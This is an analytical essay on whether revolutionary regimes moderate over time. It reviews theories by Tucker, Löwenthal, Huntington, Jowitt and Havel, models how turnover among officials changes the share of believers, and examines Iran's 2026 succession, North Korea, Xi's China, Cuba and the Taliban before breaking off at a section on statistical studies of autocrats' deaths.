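Robert Tucker, a Princeton political scientist who had worked at the American embassy in Moscow during Stalin's rule, thought the Soviet party was undergoing a change that happens to radical movements in general. In his view, a movement that survives and grows for a long time without remaking the world gradually settles into the world as it is. He called this deradicalisation and gave two main reasons for it.

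One explanation is that success gives leaders more to lose from a failed revolution or a war. A prosperous movement has members, offices, newspapers and paid posts, and a ruling party also controls a country. The other explanation is a change of leaders. People who found radical movements are often radical by temperament, while their successors have risen by running an established organisation, which takes different talents.

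Tucker's main example was the German Social Democratic Party before 1914. It had more than a million members and an official doctrine of revolution, but it spent its time winning elections and reforms. In 1895 its leaders pressed Friedrich Engels to tone down a preface he had written because they feared new laws against socialists. *The Deradicalization of Marxist Movements* quotes Engels's complaint about the "timid legalism of our friends in Berlin". When Eduard Bernstein proposed in 1899 that the party admit it had become reformist, the party condemned him, and a senior official told him privately that one did such things but did not say them. The party's leaders could not easily renounce the doctrine that held it together, so they kept it even as they changed their conduct.

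The Soviet party revised some of its stated doctrine. In 1952 Stalin still maintained that imperialism made war inevitable, but in 1956 Khrushchev announced that it no longer did. Khrushchev changed only the party's account of how world communism would arrive, and he repeated that it would.

Tucker's theory works better for foreign policy than for events inside the Soviet Union. The German party faced a state it could not overthrow, much as Soviet leaders faced a capitalist world they could not overthrow. Nothing comparable restrained them at home. By 1929 the Bolsheviks had succeeded and changed leaders, but they then became far more radical.

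The theory is also hard to refute. Tucker read the invasion of Hungary as probably defensive and the missiles in Cuba as perhaps a cheap way to correct the nuclear balance. Both readings are reasonable, but almost any use of force abroad could be explained the same way. According to a review of his 1969 book, *The Marxian Revolutionary Idea*, he considered deradicalisation the fate of all radical movements and thought Mao was partly right about the Soviet Union. Because that claim about all radical movements sets no deadline, a movement that stays radical for decades doesn't disprove it.

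### Löwenthal and Huntington: the demands of a modern economy

Richard Löwenthal, a political scientist in Berlin who had been a communist as a student, looked for the cause in the party's own aims. His 1970 essay *Development vs. Utopia in Communist Policy* argues that because communists had won power by their own efforts only in poor countries, they wanted from the beginning both a classless society without conflict and a modern economy.

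Seizing the landlords' estates could serve both the classless society and economic development, but other policies forced a choice between them. A party had to decide whether to pay everyone equally or to pay skilled workers more for the sake of industry, and whether to promote people for their working-class origins or for their ability. Löwenthal thought that each industrial advance makes a party more likely to choose development, because the country then has more to lose from another upheaval and depends more on engineers and managers.

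He compared the two main cases, the Soviet Union and China, in his part of Löwenthal, Jenkner and Glaeßner's issue of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (1984). For decades, he wrote, both seemed to have invented a perpetual motion machine for revolution, in which the party justified its power by starting one violent transformation after another. He dated the end of this in the Soviet Union to the 1961 party programme. The programme still promised communism, but the party expected further social change to come from rising output and living standards instead of new campaigns of force.

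Löwenthal's dates fit poorly with his explanation. He counted 44 years from revolution to the end of revolutionary policy in the Soviet Union and 32 in China, where he dated the end to 1981. China was much poorer and less industrial at that point than the Soviet Union had been, so if industrial progress were the main cause, China should have taken longer. Löwenthal noticed this and said that China had to give up continuous revolution before reaching a comparable level of industry. In saying so, he seems to concede that the damage done by Mao's campaigns mattered more than how far industry had advanced.

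The goal of development can also make a regime more radical. Stalin, for example, defended collectivisation as the way to pay for factories. Economic growth did not always guide policy even after the regime gave up its utopian goals. Khrushchev's successors began a huge arms programme, and although the party no longer promised paradise, Brezhnev still defended its monopoly of power in 1968 by saying that foreign enemies were trying to turn Soviet classes and nationalities against each other.

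In his 1970 essay *Social and Institutional Dynamics of One-Party Systems*, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington described a similar movement in three stages. In his account, a revolutionary party begins in a deeply divided society and leads one side against the other. During *transformation* it destroys the old order, and a dominant leader and an ideology matter most. During *consolidation* it builds its own authority, and the leader and ideology matter less. During *adaptation* it has to deal with the society it has created: managers and technical experts, groups with competing interests, critical intellectuals, and citizens who want a say in local affairs.

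Huntington thought a revolutionary party may lose its zeal simply because it has achieved its goals. He expected parties that had fought long and hard for power to be the strongest, and he thought they could survive by arbitrating among the new groups. In his review of the literature, *The Decay and Breakdown of Communist One-Party Systems*, Kalyvas (1999) regrets that nobody took this approach further, but he also finds that it left gradual reform as the only way out of one-party rule. In 1988 Huntington wrote that Gorbachev clearly did not intend to give up the party's monopoly of power, but Gorbachev gave it up less than two years later.

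Kalyvas thinks scholars repeatedly confuse decay with breakdown. Decay can last indefinitely, and the failing economies and empty slogans that now seem to explain the collapse of 1989 had earlier seemed to observers like problems the regimes could survive. Any theory of fading zeal may therefore explain why few officials would defend the system, but not why it fell in a particular autumn. However, Kalyvas uses "decay" too broadly. In 1999 he placed China, Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea together in a state of "protracted decay", although China's economy had grown rapidly for two decades and North Korea had just suffered a famine.

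### Jowitt: a combat party without a battle

Ken Jowitt, a political scientist at Berkeley, also divided the history of communist regimes into three stages, but he expected more conflict in the last one. In *Inclusion and Mobilization in European Leninist Regimes* (Jowitt 1975), he called the stages transformation, consolidation and inclusion. During consolidation, the party keeps its distance from society, and an engineer who wants political standing has to stop being mainly an engineer. During inclusion, he can have both roles, and the party consults educated people it had earlier tried only to command.

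Huntington had thought that specialists and party officials complement each other, but Jowitt thought they want different kinds of rule. Specialists want decisions to follow expertise and regular procedures. Party officials want to keep their special standing as leaders of a historic struggle, and continue to claim every political role for the party.

In a 1983 article, *Soviet Neotraditionalism*, Jowitt argued that when the struggle is over, such officials begin to behave like local lords, accepting tribute, protecting clients and handing out favours. Lenin had built the party for combat, and its discipline and privileges made sense while it had a class enemy to defeat. Once that enemy was gone, officials kept their rank but had no distinctive task to justify it. Jowitt called the result corruption, by which he meant that the party could no longer distinguish its own interests from those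 of its members, not only that officials took bribes.

In December 1982, just after Brezhnev's death, the CIA (1982) reported that members of the Soviet elite were pessimistic about public morale and feared what corruption might do to the system. Many wanted firm measures to restore discipline. So officials can notice that their party is losing its sense of purpose and want to tighten control in response.

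Jowitt also changed Weber's idea of charisma. The Ukrainian sociologist Kutuev (2000), in *Пролегомены к политической социологии ленинизма* ("Prolegomena to a Political Sociology of Leninism"), explains that Jowitt treats the party itself as the heroic leader. Even Trotsky, while he was losing to Stalin, said that one could be right only with the party and through it. This change matters for succession because members' devotion to an organisation can survive its leader's death, although the organisation still needs something heroic to do.

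One objection to Jowitt's account is that a party can find another enemy. His own examples show that his stages don't run in only one direction. He described North Korea and Albania in the 1970s as still oriented towards consolidation, and North Korea was trying to turn its whole population into a working class. He read the Cultural Revolution as an attack on both a privileged party elite and the Soviet method of bringing professionals into politics while leaving the masses out. If he was right about what keeps a combat party alive, Mao's endless class struggle was a rational but ruinous way to sustain one.

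### Havel's greengrocer

In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel asked why a regime can survive for so long after people stop believing in it. He describes a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots in his window. The greengrocer gives no thought to the world's workers. Head office had sent the sign with the vegetables, and he displays it because he could get into trouble if he didn't.

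The real message of the greengrocer's sign, Havel writes, is that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace. He would be ashamed to display a sign that said he was afraid, but with this slogan he can say that he sees nothing wrong with workers uniting. By putting it up he also helps to make obedience look normal, which adds to the pressure on other shopkeepers. Officials higher up follow the same rituals and are hardly freer to stop.

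Havel called this system "post-totalitarian" but still considered it oppressive. He would expect the regime to tolerate private disbelief but severely punish small public refusals, since one shopkeeper who takes down his sign shows everyone else that it can be done. Leaders need not be cynics. A speaker in Partisan Review (1983) said Soviet ideology no longer guided policy or gave people a reason to be loyal, but thought the leaders used its jargon naturally because they knew no other way to talk.

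The economist Timur Kuran later proposed a theory of how such obedience can collapse suddenly. As Kalyvas summarises it, each person will protest once enough others are protesting. Suppose that one man in a group of ten will protest alone, a second will join when he sees one protester, a third when he sees two, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the second man instead waits until he sees two protesters, the first man protests alone. The two groups differ only in one man's willingness to protest, and outsiders could not tell them apart beforehand.

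Havel's essay describes a regime that has already lost its zeal more than it explains how that happened. It was also written in a country that Soviet troops had invaded ten years earlier. The greengrocer may have conformed partly because he remembered the tanks, and the Czechoslovak party lost power within weeks in 1989, once people no longer expected the tanks to return.

In 1996 Linz and Stepan divided post-totalitarian regimes into three types. In an *early* post-totalitarian regime, officials have restrained the leader but most of the regime's controls remain. A *mature* one, such as Hungary in the 1980s, has changed in almost every respect, but nobody may challenge the party's right to rule. A *frozen* one, such as Czechoslovakia after 1977, tolerates a few critics but has otherwise stopped changing.

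These distinctions help predict how a regime will end. A mature regime contains reformers who can negotiate with an opposition, as they did in Hungary in 1989. A frozen regime has few such people, so it is more likely to collapse in a crisis. But the categories explain less about why one regime freezes while another matures. Kalyvas's complaint that earlier scholars of one-party rule had offered typologies in place of explanations partly applies here too.

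Linz and Stepan also allowed for a different outcome, which they called *sultanism*, after Weber. The ruler treats the state as his personal property, and neither law nor ideology restrains him. They thought Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania combined sultanism with totalitarian rule. If officials never manage to restrain the ruler, he can therefore become more arbitrary even as ideology loses its hold on the regime.

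### Replacing five per cent a year

Several of these theories assume that newcomers care less about the revolution than its founders did. If so, turnover alone could reduce a party's zeal without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 5 per cent of officials leave each year, whatever their age or rank, and new recruits replace them. After *t* years the founders' share of officials is 0.95 to the power *t*. It falls to half in about thirteen and a half years, to 36 per cent after twenty years and to 13 per cent after forty.

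How this affects belief depends on who joins. For example, 80 per cent of the founders might be true believers, but only 20 per cent of recruits once the party controls good jobs. If the party recruited more carefully, the share of believers among each year's recruits might instead be four-fifths of the share among current officials.

| Years after the revolution | Founders still in office | Believers, if 20% of recruits believe | Believers, if the party recruits carefully |
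|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 56% | 72% |
| 20 | 36% | 42% | 65% |
| 40 | 13% | 28% | 54% |

If most recruits join to advance their careers, believers become a minority in less than fourteen years, but with careful recruitment they are still a majority after forty. If recruits were as likely to believe as the people they replaced, turnover would not change the share of believers. This makes Mao's plan to train and test "millions of successors" seem more reasonable, though he had no reliable way of telling a believer from someone who acted like one.

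The calculation is least accurate at the top, where founders can stay much longer than other officials, as Deng and Chen Yun did. It is also unreliable during purges. If 30 per cent of officials lose their posts each year for three years, only 34 per cent of the founders remain, slightly fewer than after twenty years without purges. Stalin replaced his officials at roughly this rate during his purges, but this did not make him milder. New recruits may care little for doctrine, but they will still carry it out while they fear the ruler.

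### If the ruler did not die

These writers' arguments suggest different answers about what would happen under a ruler who never died, though none of them set out to address that question. Tucker wrote that Stalin's death "precipitated" the changes that followed. On his theory, a surviving founder would still have more to lose as the regime succeeded, but he would probably resist his own temperament less than his successors would have to resist theirs. The regime might become more moderate abroad but remain radical at home for as long as he lived.

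Huntington would also expect a delay, because a party cannot easily develop its own authority while one man stands above it. Linz and Stepan would expect officials to fail to restrain him by agreement, though the people below him could still lose their belief. The regime would probably freeze or, if he also stopped caring about doctrine, become sultanistic.

Jowitt and Havel give the ruler's death much less importance. Jowitt would expect the party to become corrupt even under an immortal leader, unless the leader kept finding it battles to fight. Havel thought ritual had made power in post-totalitarian states almost anonymous, so that it passed smoothly from one dull official to another. An immortal official would therefore have made little difference to the greengrocer. But a ruler with Stalin's power could change the slogans overnight, so Havel's argument applies only once the rituals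 bind the ruler too.

Löwenthal gives the most useful answer because he describes the same plan under two rulers. In 1951 Khrushchev, then in charge of farming under Stalin, proposed moving collective farmers into new "agrotowns" and shrinking their private plots. Other leaders doubted the country had enough building materials and feared the peasants would produce less, and Stalin let the plan drop. Economic need could stop a radical project even under Stalin.

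But Stalin had not given up, and in 1952 he proposed the more drastic step of ending all market exchange between the collective farms and the state. That autumn's party congress did not adopt the idea. Löwenthal suspects that senior officials were quietly resisting it, and that this may be why Stalin replaced the Politburo with a much larger body full of new members. According to Khrushchev, Stalin was also preparing another purge when he died.

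Khrushchev revived the agrotowns in 1959, when he was the leader himself. This time the move was supposed to be voluntary, because he believed the party could no longer transform society through mass terror. The campaign made progress only where local officials applied heavy pressure, and farming suffered there. He therefore abandoned it, though he was still in power and still attached to the idea.

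The comparison suggests that a ruler's death matters mainly because it ends his power to punish people who resist him. He can also lose that power while alive, or choose not to use it. But the deaths of Stalin and Mao did more than provide a convenient time for change, because each man had shown that he could hold back the other pressures.

A ruler who lived on would also outlast most of the people who made the revolution with him. If 5 per cent of officials were replaced each year, about seven in eight of his original officials would be gone after forty years. He might then be one of the last believers in his own government, surrounded by careerists who had learned the slogans to get promoted. Whether they could weaken his orders would depend on how well he could monitor them.

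## 1979 to 2026: regimes that stayed radical or became more ideological again

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the overthrow of Iran's shah in 1979, died in June 1989. His government had killed thousands of opponents, including several thousand prisoners in the summer of 1988 alone. It had also fought Iraq for eight years, until Khomeini accepted a ceasefire, a decision he compared to drinking poison. The new rulers inherited a wrecked economy and a population worn out by the war, and with Khomeini gone, many observers expected them to moderate. In 1993 Fariba Adelkhah, Jean-François Bayart and Olivier Roy published a book called *Thermidor en Iran*.

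Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, president from 1989 to 1997, tried to put economic growth first. He sold state firms, borrowed abroad, invited exiled businessmen home and repaired relations with Saudi Arabia. But inflation reached almost 50 per cent in 1995, and conservatives in parliament resisted much of his programme. Iranian agents also kept killing exiles. In 1992 they shot three Kurdish leaders and their translator in a Berlin restaurant, and a German court later found that Iran's top leaders had ordered the killings.

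### Elected reformers, unelected vetoes

The Islamic Republic has an elected president and parliament, but the supreme leader, a cleric who holds office for life, commands the armed forces and appoints the head of the judiciary. He also names half of the twelve-member Guardian Council, which can strike down laws and decides who may stand for election. Ali Khamenei, who succeeded Khomeini as supreme leader, was a cleric of middling rank, and the regime changed its constitution in 1989 so that he would qualify.

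Mohammad Khatami won the presidency in 1997 with nearly 70 per cent of the vote, promising the rule of law and a freer press, and his allies won parliament in 2000. That April the courts closed more than a dozen reformist newspapers within days. When the new parliament tried to loosen the press law, Khamenei ordered it to drop the bill, and it obeyed. Khatami then proposed a law to limit the Guardian Council's power over candidates, but the Council had to approve the law and refused. Before the 2004 election the Council barred more than 2,000 candidates, including about 80 sitting members of parliament.

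The Revolutionary Guards, the army Khomeini had created to protect the revolution, backed these vetoes. During student protests in July 1999, 24 of their commanders wrote to Khatami that their patience was running out. Khatami never called his voters onto the streets, partly because he feared bloodshed. He held the second-highest post in Iran's system, whereas Gorbachev had held the highest in the Soviet system when he began his reforms. In a speech in July 2000, Khamenei accused the United States of trying to repeat the Soviet collapse in Iran and said that Khatami was no Gorbachev.

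In 2005 Rafsanjani ran for president again and lost to Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the hardline mayor of Tehran. According to CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader’s son as successor* (2026), Khamenei's son Mojtaba had mobilised the Guards' networks for Ahmadinejad. Millions protested in 2009 that Ahmadinejad's re-election was fraudulent, and the regime crushed the protests.

### An army with a business empire

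Rafsanjani had helped make the Guards rich. After the war with Iraq he encouraged them to earn money by rebuilding the country, and their engineering arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, went on to build dams, roads and pipelines. In May 2004 the Guards closed Tehran's new international airport on its opening day because a Turkish-led company was to run it. In 2009 a consortium linked to them bought a controlling share in the national telephone company for about $7.8 billion. Estimates of their share of the economy vary so widely that none is very reliable.

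Trotsky, Djilas and Mao all expected comfortable officials to lose interest in revolution. The Guards' commanders may have lost some interest too, but their property gave them reasons to stay hostile to the West. Sanctions keep out foreign competitors and make smuggling profitable, and letting in foreign investors would threaten both advantages. This explanation has limits, because sanctions also shrink the economy the Guards profit from, and Khamenei accepted a nuclear agreement in 2015 to get them lifted. Still, officials' wish for comfort moderates a regime only if they expect to do better under a milder policy.

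### A new supreme leader in wartime

American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, then 86, on 28 February 2026. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Power had passed from father to son in a regime founded by overthrowing a monarchy. The other contenders included Khomeini's grandson Hassan, who was close to the reformists. One member of the Assembly said it had followed the late leader's advice to choose someone "hated by the enemy", according to Geo News' *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* (2026).

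The Guards had prepared to lose their leaders. A deputy defence minister said that every commander had named replacements three ranks down (Reuters, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say*). The Guards lost several commanders in 2025 and another on the first day of the war, but they kept fighting.

In a Reuters analysis of 28 April, three people familiar with the leadership's discussions said that Mojtaba mostly approved what the commanders had already decided. He had been badly wounded in the strikes and communicated through the Guards' men or by audio link. According to the broadcaster RTVI's summary of the same report, two Iranian sources said that the leaders were choosing only between a hard line and a harder one. US President Donald Trump, however, called the surviving leaders "very rational" and "not radicalized", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s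 New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) notes.

Events in the summer gave Trump's view little support. Iran and the United States signed an interim agreement on 17 June, and about ten days later Iranian forces attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In October, Gholamhossein Karbaschi, a reformist former mayor of Tehran, complained on state television that the attack had wrecked a deal that favoured Iran, and asked who had ordered it. A spokesman for the Guards answered that the armed forces do nothing without the approval of senior officials, and that the attack was a response to American breaches. The National's *Iran should reach deal with US to end war, reformist says* (2026) reports the exchange.

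Other people in the system also wanted to stop the war. President Masoud Pezeshkian's camp warned of economic collapse, while hardliners demanded total victory and tighter social control, according to Ynet's *United at the front, divided at home* (2026). Khatami and another former president, Hassan Rouhani, called for an honourable end to the war, according to Hilotin's *Iran ex-presidents call for 'dignified end to war' as fatigue grows* (2026). Rouhani's call for the public to have a say on ending it led to demands for his arrest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's ex-president calls for public say on ending Iran war*.

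In August Mojtaba chose Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards from 1981 to 1997, as his representative on the Supreme National Security Council, and Pezeshkian made him the council's secretary. Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) interprets that month's changes as preparation for a long conflict. By late November Rezaei had appointed officials to deal with energy, infrastructure and food, which Pezeshkian's ministers normally handle. By then a US naval blockade had cut off most oil exports, and the government had begun rolling power cuts, according to Stephen N R's *Iran's quiet power shift* (2026).

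On 29 November parliament voted 165 to 70, with eight abstentions, to approve the outline of a bill to reorganise the intelligence ministry, as The Levant Files' *Iran’s Wartime Power Shift* (2026) reports. The Guardian Council still had to review the bill. The minister has always had to be a cleric. The bill would open the post to anyone with a master's degree, expertise in intelligence and ten years in management, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran’s supreme leader orders intelligence ministry overhaul* (2026). The speaker, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, who had signed the commanders' letter to Khatami in 1999, said Mojtaba had ordered the overhaul.

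Saeid Golkar, a political scientist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, thinks Iran is changing from a theocracy run by clerics into one run by its security forces. If he is right, part of the change fits what Weber described, since religious standing matters less for some jobs and training matters more. A soldier also took power in France in 1799, after the committed revolutionaries had lost control. But Iran's soldiers have so far made the regime more confrontational abroad. At home, Mojtaba has told the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, to extend its reach in society. At least six senior clerics have meanwhile endorsed him as a religious authority whom believers should follow, so the doctrine is again changing to suit the man in office.

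The 2026 succession was not an ordinary one. Foreign bombing would harden almost any government, and nobody knows whom the Assembly would have chosen if Khamenei had died naturally. The outcome is also still open. Israel National News' *Iran’s leader orders end to ‘neither war nor peace’* reported that on 9 November Pezeshkian said Mojtaba had ordered an end to the state of "neither war nor peace", and that Pezeshkian spoke of negotiating with dignity. So economic pressure may yet force a settlement, although the Guards were stronger after nine months of it than before.

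### North Korea: a successor who cannot denounce the founder

Kim Il-sung faced a possible Thermidor six months after Khrushchev's secret speech. In August 1956, several senior officials attacked his personality cult at a Central Committee meeting. He expelled them, but Soviet and Chinese delegations flew to Pyongyang and made him take them back. The delegations soon left, Moscow became preoccupied with Hungary, and Kim purged his critics for good.

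Kim Il-sung then arranged for his son Kim Jong-il to succeed him. A North Korean political dictionary of 1970 had called hereditary succession a reactionary custom of exploiting societies, but the next edition dropped the entry. Kim Jong-il took over when his father died in 1994, and Kim Jong-un when Kim Jong-il died in 2011.

Khrushchev gained by calling Stalin a criminal, but Kim Jong-un would destroy his own claim to rule if he condemned Kim Il-sung, because he rules as Kim Il-sung's grandson. Many high officials are in a similar position, since the state ranks families partly by what their ancestors did and places the descendants of Kim Il-sung's guerrilla comrades near the top.

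Andrei Lankov, a Russian historian who studied in Pyongyang, adds another reason in *The Real North Korea* (2013). Soviet officials could let their system fall and keep the factories. North Korean officials live next to a much richer Korean state, and if their regime fell, South Korean companies would probably take over the economy and South Korean courts might put the officials on trial. They have as much reason to want safety and comfort as Soviet officials did, but they need to keep the regime in power to have either.

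The economy has still changed a great deal. State food rations collapsed in the famine of the 1990s, which killed somewhere between several hundred thousand and more than two million people. Survivors traded to stay alive, and the state gradually came to tolerate and tax their markets. By the late 2010s the country had more than 400 official markets. Traders known as *donju*, or "masters of money", financed apartment blocks in partnership with state agencies. Kim Jong-un built the elite a ski resort, a water park and, in 2025, a huge beach resort.

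The terror has continued. A UN commission estimated in 2014 that North Korea's political prison camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people. In 2013 Kim Jong-un had his uncle Jang Song-thaek, one of the most powerful men in the country, executed. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and music. The UN human rights office concluded in 2025 that surveillance had grown more pervasive over the previous decade. Since 2020 the government has also tried to move the grain trade from markets back into state shops.

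Hereditary rulers can still change policy. Around the start of 2024 Kim Jong-un abandoned peaceful reunification with South Korea, a central aim of his father and grandfather, and had a monument to it demolished. He could do this because nobody was allowed to call it a correction of the founder's mistakes. North Korea is therefore better evidence that a regime can avoid repudiating its founder than that it can avoid all change.

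### Xi Jinping and the return of ideology

China had already moderated a great deal when Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. In March 2018 the legislature removed Deng's two-term limit on the presidency, with only two delegates voting against the change. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022. The limit had never applied to that post, so the 2018 vote mattered mainly as a signal to officials that they should not plan for a successor.

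Xi's worry about the Soviet Union resembles Mao's. Soon after taking office, Xi told officials that the Soviet party had collapsed because its ideals and beliefs had wavered, that rejecting Lenin and Stalin had thrown Soviet thinking into confusion, and that in the end nobody was man enough to resist. In 2013 a party directive, Document Number Nine, warned against constitutional democracy, a free press and "historical nihilism", meaning criticism of the party's past. "Xi Jinping Thought" was added to the party constitution in 2017 and to school textbooks in 2021.

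His campaign against corruption let him do this without the consent of officials who had been comfortable for decades. By 2022 party investigators had opened more than four million cases. Zhou Yongkang, who had run the police and courts, went to prison for life in 2015. Because so many officials had taken money, Xi could investigate almost anyone he chose. Their private wealth had given them a reason to protect the reforms, but it was also evidence he could use against them.

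The purges later reached men Xi had promoted himself. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, whose father had fought alongside Xi's. These men faced prison and disgrace rather than execution, as Stalin's generals had, but the protection that Deng's generation gave to the losers of political fights has become much weaker.

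Observers disagree about whether Xi believes in the doctrine or uses it to keep control. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that he believes in it. Rudd says Xi has moved politics and the economy towards the Marxist-Leninist left and foreign policy towards nationalism, and that he announced these moves in speeches years before they happened. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, in *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024), put more weight on the party's domination and national greatness than on Marxist economics.

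A leaked American embassy cable from 2009 records a conversation with a man who had known Xi when both were young. He said Xi had survived the Cultural Revolution by becoming "redder than red", cared little for money and was extremely ambitious. He also described Xi as an elitist who believed that only a committed party leadership could keep China stable. One acquaintance's memories are weak evidence, but he shared them before Xi took power, when fewer people had a motive to flatter or condemn him.

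Most of what Xi has done fits both views. From 2020 his government punished technology companies, and in 2021 it largely abolished the private tutoring industry, at great cost to investors. These measures look like the work of a believer restraining capital, but they also humbled billionaires who might have become independent of the party. In 2025 he shook hands with the same entrepreneurs because the economy needed them. He has also warned against generous welfare payments, which is an odd position for someone on the economic left.

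Mao's conduct suggests a better test, which is whether a leader will put doctrine ahead of the party's control. Mao was willing to wreck the party to save the revolution, while Xi has never let a doctrinal aim weaken the party's control. Xi's one clear attempt to remake a whole people by force was in Xinjiang, where the authorities detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017 for political and cultural "re-education". Even this served national unity and security more than class struggle. Xi probably does believe that China needs the party and that the party needs discipline and faith. That belief can justify a great deal of coercion, but it also serves his own interests as the party's leader.

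### Cuba and the Taliban

Cuba has changed its economy more than its politics. After Fidel Castro fell ill in 2006, his brother Raúl took over and let Cubans run small businesses, sell their homes and travel. Miguel Díaz-Canel, born after the revolution, became president in 2018 and party leader in 2021. His government now has a programme of 176 economic and social measures, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026), and some of them widen the role of private firms. The government also holds more than 1,300 political prisoners, according to 14ymedio's *EE UU y el régimen cubano han discutido la liberación*.

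Since January 2026 the United States has blocked oil deliveries to Cuba and threatened military action, according to El Nuevo Día's *Cuba asegura que su futuro “no se decidirá jamás” desde Estados Unidos* (2026). Cuba's foreign minister says in Cubadebate's *Antes cambiará la política de EE.UU. que los cubanos nos cansemos* (2026) that the government is willing to talk but refuses to accept political change as a condition. In El País's interview *Después de que se muera Raúl, Díaz-Canel no aguantará más*, Carlos Alzugaray, a retired Cuban diplomat who joined the foreign ministry in 1961, says he expects political reform only when Raúl Castro dies. The newspaper also cites independent estimates that a military holding company controls about 40 per cent of the economy. Raúl is 95, so Alzugaray's forecast may soon be tested, though American pressure will make the result hard to interpret.

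The Taliban retook Afghanistan in August 2021 after twenty years out of power and two changes of leader. Some of their negotiators had hinted at a milder government, but in March 2022 the Taliban cancelled the reopening of girls' secondary schools on the morning the girls arrived. Hibatullah Akhundzada, the supreme leader in Kandahar, had overruled ministers in Kabul who wanted foreign aid and recognition. That December the government banned women from universities. Abbas Stanekzai, a deputy foreign minister, publicly called for girls' secondary schools to reopen and left the country soon afterwards.

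Akhundzada also banned opium growing in 2022. The UN drugs office found that cultivation fell by 95 per cent within a year and that farmers' income from the crop dropped by more than $1 billion. A ruler interested mainly in revenue would hardly have chosen this policy in a starving country, even though traders with stockpiles gained from the higher prices. Akhundzada looks like an ideologue, and his rule shows how little pragmatic officials can do when one man can overrule them, as Mao overruled Deng in 1962.

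### Why violent revolutions last

Levitsky and Way trace the long lives of such regimes to the wars that their early radicalism provokes. In their book and the 2020 *World Politics* article they wrote with Lachapelle and Adam Casey, they explain how the fighting gives the winners three advantages:

- The elite is cohesive, because people who have fought together against a deadly enemy regard defection as treason.
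- The army and police are loyal, because the revolutionaries built them during the fighting and filled them with their own people.
- No rival centres of power remain, because the war gave the rulers a reason and the means to destroy landowners, independent churches, the old army and other parties.

Iran followed this sequence closely. Iraq invaded in September 1980, partly because the revolution had left Iran in chaos and partly because Khomeini was calling on Iraqis to rise up. The war turned the Guards from a militia into a large army. During the war, the clerics also removed the elected president, Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, and destroyed the armed left. Rezaei took command of the Guards in the war's second year, at about 27, and Mojtaba Khamenei served at the front at 17. That generation still runs the country 47 years after the revolution. A long war can therefore delay generational change,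 because the young people who fight in it can become a second set of founders.

The survival figures come from only twenty revolutionary cases, so adding or removing one regime changes them by several percentage points. The definition excludes North Korea, which would strengthen the result if added. It also excludes Ethiopia's Derg, because that regime came from inside the old army. The Derg, a committee of officers, nationalised the land, killed tens of thousands of people and fell to rebels after 17 years, so counting it would weaken the result.

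A deeper problem is that Levitsky and Way's theory is hard to test. Scholars who judge how cohesive an elite was usually already know whether the regime survived, and may infer cohesion from survival alone. The theory also allows radicalism to destroy a regime early or preserve it for decades, so neither outcome is clear evidence against it. Iran in 2026 is a rare test that came after the theory was published. The regime lost its supreme leader and many commanders to a far stronger enemy. As Levitsky and Way would have expected, neither the elite nor the Guards had split by December.

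None of this shows that a long-lived regime still has its zeal. Mexico's ruling party is on their list and held power until 2000, but its last great radical, Lázaro Cárdenas, left the presidency in 1940, and his successors governed largely in the interests of business. Angola's ruling party gave up Marxism-Leninism in 1990, went on to win its civil war, and still rules. The daughter of one of its presidents became Africa's richest woman. A revolutionary war leaves a regime with a loyal army and no rivals, and these help its leaders stay in power just as much when they only want to be rich.

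### What is left of a law of cooling

These cases do not follow a common timetable, although Brinton and Tucker both described something like a natural course for revolutions. Mass terror in the Soviet Union ended within weeks of Stalin's death, but two rulers have died in North Korea without a comparable change. China moderated for more than thirty years, then partly reversed course under Xi Jinping, whose father had suffered in Mao's purges.

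These cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that revolutionary regimes have tended to moderate when the old ruler died, when his successors could gain by disowning his policies, and when officials expected moderation to make them safer and richer. North Korea lacks the last two conditions, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards have had reason to doubt that moderation would benefit them. Where one man can still overrule everyone else, as in Kandahar, officials' wishes have little effect. Xi's record suggests that these conditions can disappear after a regime has moderated.

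The later rulers had also learned from the earlier cases. Mao and Kim Il-sung both took precautions because Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, Khamenei made speeches about Gorbachev, and Xi's party had its officials watch a documentary about the Soviet collapse. Mao's precautions failed, but Kim's have worked for seventy years. Stalin had no such example to study, so the next revolutionary regime will probably moderate less readily than the Soviet Union did.

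## Since 2005: statistics on what follows when autocrats die, age or stay

Stalin and Mao are the best-known rulers whose deaths opened the way to moderation, but two cases can't show what usually happens. Since 2005, economists and political scientists have tried to find out by compiling as many cases as they could of autocrats dying, being removed or ruling for a long time. Most studied economic growth, democracy, war or regime survival, because these are easier to measure than terror or belief.

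### Fifty-seven deaths

Comparing a country before and after a change of ruler is usually misleading. A slump can provoke a coup, for example, and the economy may then recover no matter who takes over. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of a heart attack has little to do with the economy, and Jones and Olken could not predict these deaths from earlier growth.

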